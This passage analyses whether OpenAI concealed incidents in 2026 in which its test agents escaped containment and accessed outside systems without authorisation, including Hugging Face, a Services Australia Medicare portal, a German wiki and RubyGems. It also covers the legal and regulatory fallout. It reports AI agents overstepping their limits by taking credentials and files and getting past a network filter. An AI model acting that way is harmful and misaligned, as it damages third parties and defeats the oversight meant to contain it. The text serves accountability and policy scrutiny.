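When OpenAI "knew" also depends on whose knowledge counts. The company says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July, although one of its teams had seen such messages in May. The company's knowledge would date from 26 May if the law counts what any employee knew, but might date from late July if it counts only what senior managers understood. Prosecutors would have to argue about this eight-week difference before they could call any silence deliberate.

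OpenAI (2026) posted its first public statement on 21 July and did not mention the earlier alerts. The statement credited the company's security team with discovering the activity internally, which was true of the 19 July alert but gave readers a better impression of the monitoring than the full history would have. OpenAI called the findings preliminary and promised a full report, which it delivered five weeks later. The statement looks like a half-truth if its drafters already knew about the June alert, but if they had not yet connected that alert to the one in July, it was the kind of incomplete first account that most companies give early in a crisis.

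### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident began when OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the agent had trouble getting the figures, it found a way to run commands on a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's statement that the agent took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patient records. OpenAI's agents also used the systems of three other Australian agencies, mostly with less serious results.

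The table compares the two incidents.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 to 13 July | 18 June (US time) |
| Earliest known warning | 26 May, when a team saw agents online without permission | None before the review of old tests |
| OpenAI says it knew | 20 July | Mid-August; recorded internally by 12 August |
| OpenAI told those affected | 20 July | 10 September |
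| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July, from OpenAI | 24 September, from Australia's prime minister |
| Time from knowledge to notice | Same day | 29 days |

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. He counted almost three months from the access in June. OpenAI apparently did not know about the access for about eight weeks, until it reviewed old tests after the Hugging Face attack. It then took another 29 days to give notice. If the state laws on AI incidents had covered this one, New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August.

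OpenAI says it delayed notifying the agencies because it wanted to finish its investigation and give them a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The explanation is plausible, but the notice it eventually sent was only five paragraphs long.

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, based on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament in November. Staff at Services Australia opened the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. They told the national cyber agency that afternoon, but the prime minister's office didn't hear until 19 September. The agency's security chief also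 planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The government was therefore partly responsible for the public's wait after 10 September.

The email's content is harder to defend than its address. OpenAI's security team wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but less than three weeks later the company acknowledged that the model had retrieved some. Staff may have discovered this after sending the email, which would make it an honest mistake in an unfinished review. If they already knew, they concealed a safety failure by misstating it to a government. Internal records from early September should show an investigator whether they knew.

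Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September. According to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny, Marles said Altman did not mention the access. The omission would be damaging if Altman knew about the access and how serious it was, but the security team's records do not establish what he knew.

There is also good evidence against deliberate hiding. OpenAI reported the access even though nobody in Australia had noticed it. A company that considered only the consequences for itself might have kept quiet, although the chance of detection was rising because by September several US states were investigating OpenAI and asking it to preserve documents. In its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the access was unauthorised and that it should have handled its response better.

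An Australian taskforce is examining whether the late notice broke any law, but government sources thought a violation unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the broadcaster ABC. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be prompt, complete and correctly addressed, and that OpenAI's was not. Australia's planned reforms would make some of those expectations mandatory.

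### A silence that OpenAI chose

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it. According to a later Reuters article carried by CNA, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised to write criteria for disclosing unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach.

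Of the known incidents, this comes closest to concealment, because staff knew what had happened and decided to say nothing. But it may not count as a safety failure, since OpenAI can fairly say that it had no reporting rule for such cases. Less reassuringly, the company decided it needed such a rule only after journalists had found the wiki. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, only after outsiders had made it public.

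### California's complaint

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its main business. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* called it the first state lawsuit specifically about the cyberattacks. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

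"Ignored or missed" covers two kinds of conduct. OpenAI's assurances were wrong but perhaps sincere if staff missed the signs, but if managers understood the signs and kept promising close oversight, they knowingly misled the public. The state may not have to prove which occurred, because California's consumer law can penalise a statement that is likely to deceive people even if the speaker did not intend it to.

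The complaint makes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, the state's general law against unfair business practices. The second is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community, and the state argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Because neither claim is under SB 53, California could win both without a court deciding that OpenAI concealed a safety failure.

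Bonta may have avoided SB 53 because these events mostly fall outside its reporting duty. To use the law's ban on false statements, the state would have to show that OpenAI's general assurances about testing were statements about catastrophic risk, which the older laws don't require.

The most serious allegation about secrecy is that OpenAI withheld information from the state's investigation. Bonta's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

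Refusing to answer differs from concealment because the investigator can see the refusal and ask a judge to overrule it. Companies often dispute how much a subpoena covers, sometimes with good reason. In its opening allegations, the complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding information from the investigation, not of falsifying or destroying it.

#### Is it 80 violations or several million?

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number may include both serious and minor break-ins. OpenAI's disclosure of the number counts somewhat in its favour on concealment, although the state says it has not received the details.

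California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation per loss of control, 80 losses of control would cost each defendant up to $200,000. The two named defendants would together owe up to $400,000, about three minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the rate Axios reported in September. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, 80 violations would come to $80 million.

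A court could instead count the customers who received a misleading assurance. At $2,500 each, 600,000 violations would bring one defendant's maximum penalty to $1.5 billion, the smaller of the two fines needed at 20% detection in the earlier example. California has nearly 40 million people, so ChatGPT could easily have more than 600,000 users there. The judge would probably impose much less than the maximum, but counting customers rather than incidents could raise that maximum several thousandfold.

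The other remedies may matter more. The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely, the return of money obtained through unfair practices, and disgorgement of profits. Disgorgement would be hard to calculate because the research model behind most of the attack was never on sale. The state could try to recover what OpenAI saved by testing cheaply, much as prosecutors based Boeing's fine on the training costs it avoided. A court order on testing would not require this calculation, and OpenAI could face contempt penalties for disobeying it.

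### OpenAI's answer

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

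The reports are unusually frank for a company facing lawsuits. OpenAI published the dates of its own missed alerts, and much of the case against it now relies on that document. It also brought in two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and the days when staff worked out what had happened. The analysis can therefore help explain what the agents did, but it provides little check on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew.

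OpenAI introduced the disclosure process on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected behaviour. Any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the deadlines as six business days for a case that is ready to publish and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify an outside organisation, have no fixed deadline.

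This exception covers the cases where speed matters most. Under the six-day rule, OpenAI would have published a report on the Medicare access by about 20 August, but it would probably have classed the case as complex. A better rule would require a short notice to the affected organisation within days, followed by a full report once the investigation ended. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish, and one of the first six reports described an event from October 2025, 11 months earlier. The framework is still an improvement, partly because outsiders can now hold the company to a written promise.

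OpenAI has also stopped some of its work. On 25 July, it halted all training and use of the research model behind the attack, and of models derived from it. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was delaying the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. In September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter, and OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. These pauses probably cost the company far more than California's penalties would if a court counted 80 violations. But OpenAI decided when they began and can end them without anyone's approval, whereas Cruise had to satisfy a regulator to get its permits back.

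Pusateri's point about other laboratories helps OpenAI somewhat against the nuisance claim, because a court may ask whether OpenAI was more careless than its competitors. It helps much less against the claim that OpenAI misled people, because if every developer struggles to contain its agents, a company that promised constant oversight had even more reason to word that promise carefully.

### What OpenAI promised California in 2025

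Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI. The company needed state officials' approval for the restructuring it completed in October 2025, which gave its for-profit business a new legal form and removed the limits on investors' returns. In exchange for Bonta's consent, OpenAI signed a binding agreement that included safety commitments. One of them requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico article.

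OpenAI said in July that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the attack and receiving regular briefings on new controls. This shows that the committee was involved after the attack, but it matters more for the agreement whether the committee had reviewed the research model before the hacking tests began.

Since the agreement is binding, the attorney general could presumably ask a court to enforce it. He would first have to prove a breach, and OpenAI could argue that the duty to review each model applies to models it plans to release, not to an internal prototype. The committee might also have reviewed the tests and wrongly approved them in good faith, which would not break a promise to hold a review. Even if the state won, a court would be more likely to order OpenAI to keep its promise than to fine it, unless the agreement sets a penalty. Neither claim in California's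 lawsuit is for breach of this agreement.

Outside groups seem to have little say. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 organisations wrote to Bonta asking him to revisit the deal because of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition thought the deal did not adequately protect the nonprofit's mission or its charitable assets, but Bonta could choose whether to act on the letter.

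### Florida and Texas go after Altman

Two other states want to hold Altman personally liable, but over ChatGPT rather than the agents. Florida sued first, on 1 June, several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers, while knowing that it was dangerous. According to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company at a news conference of suppressing internal safety warnings. Florida has not yet proved this accusation, but doing so would show something very close to concealment.

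Florida's case against Altman is that he personally approved ChatGPT's features, directed its safety policies and profited from the alleged deception. The complaint also repeats accusations that he is dishonest, some of which go back to his brief removal in 2023. Those accusations may make a jury doubt him, but they don't show that he knew of a particular warning about ChatGPT and hid it.

PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims and remedies that include penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, disgorgement and an injunction. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, so how violations are counted matters at least as much there as in California.

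Texas sued on 23 October under its own deceptive trade practices law, and also asks for up to $10,000 per violation. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to bar minors from ChatGPT and to get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models. This expert would have more power than most independent monitors, who do not decide which products a company may sell. The court would need clear criteria for approval, or the expert could end up setting national AI policy through a Texas consumer case.

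The two lawsuits should not count as independent evidence. Both complaints attribute OpenAI's rise to a "web of deceit" and continue in almost the same words, with Texans in place of Floridians. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate when he sued. These facts don't make the allegations false, but the second complaint adds less support for them than it seems to. OpenAI replied that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and supports rules that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

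A judgment against Altman would change his incentives, because he would have to pay some of the penalty himself instead of leaving it all to OpenAI's shareholders. It would not have this effect if OpenAI or an insurer were allowed to pay for him.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement. Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during hacking tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that an outside testing partner, Irregular, had set up the tests incorrectly, so models that were supposed to be in a simulation had a real internet connection. The models got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services.

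The two cases differ in how much the developer could have known. OpenAI's agents broke through barriers, and alarms went off weeks before the attack. Anthropic's models used a connection that should not have been there, and may not have set off any alarm. To find a case like that, a developer has to review its own test records, as OpenAI did to find the Medicare access, and it deserves some credit for doing so.

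Anthropic does not look clearly better on timing. About three months passed between its earliest known breach and its announcement, similar to the 84 days in the Medicare case. How much of that was late notice depends on when its staff discovered each breach. Anthropic's first account was also incomplete, since Reuters reported that it disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, have also reported incidents months after they happened.

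This supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread. It also suggests that developers tend to disclose such incidents after another company has done so, perhaps because the publicity prompts them to look for similar incidents, or because being second is less embarrassing.

### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

The European Commission's AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent requests about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed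 their risk assessments. KultureGeek reports that the office sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November.

Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would not be a finding against either company and could end without a fine.

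Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies at all (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's research model was never on the market, and both companies' agents were taking part in internal tests. On this reading, the act would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during research.

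The opposing argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks, including those that arise during development. The requirement to address development risks would have very little effect if the exemption covered every test. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested avoiding this conflict by treating the incidents as evidence that the companies assessed their risks badly.

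This approach looks strongest for models that were already on sale. OpenAI described only one of its two models as pre-release, so the Commission could focus on whether the company had properly assessed what GPT-5.6 Sol might do. But the research model did most of the damage. A narrow ruling could also give developers a reason to run their riskiest tests on models they never intend to sell.

Timing may cause a further dispute, because the incidents happened before the Commission gained its power to impose fines in August. The companies replied afterwards. If the Commission used its formal power to demand information, it could fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer about the incidents, even if a court later ruled that the tests were exempt.
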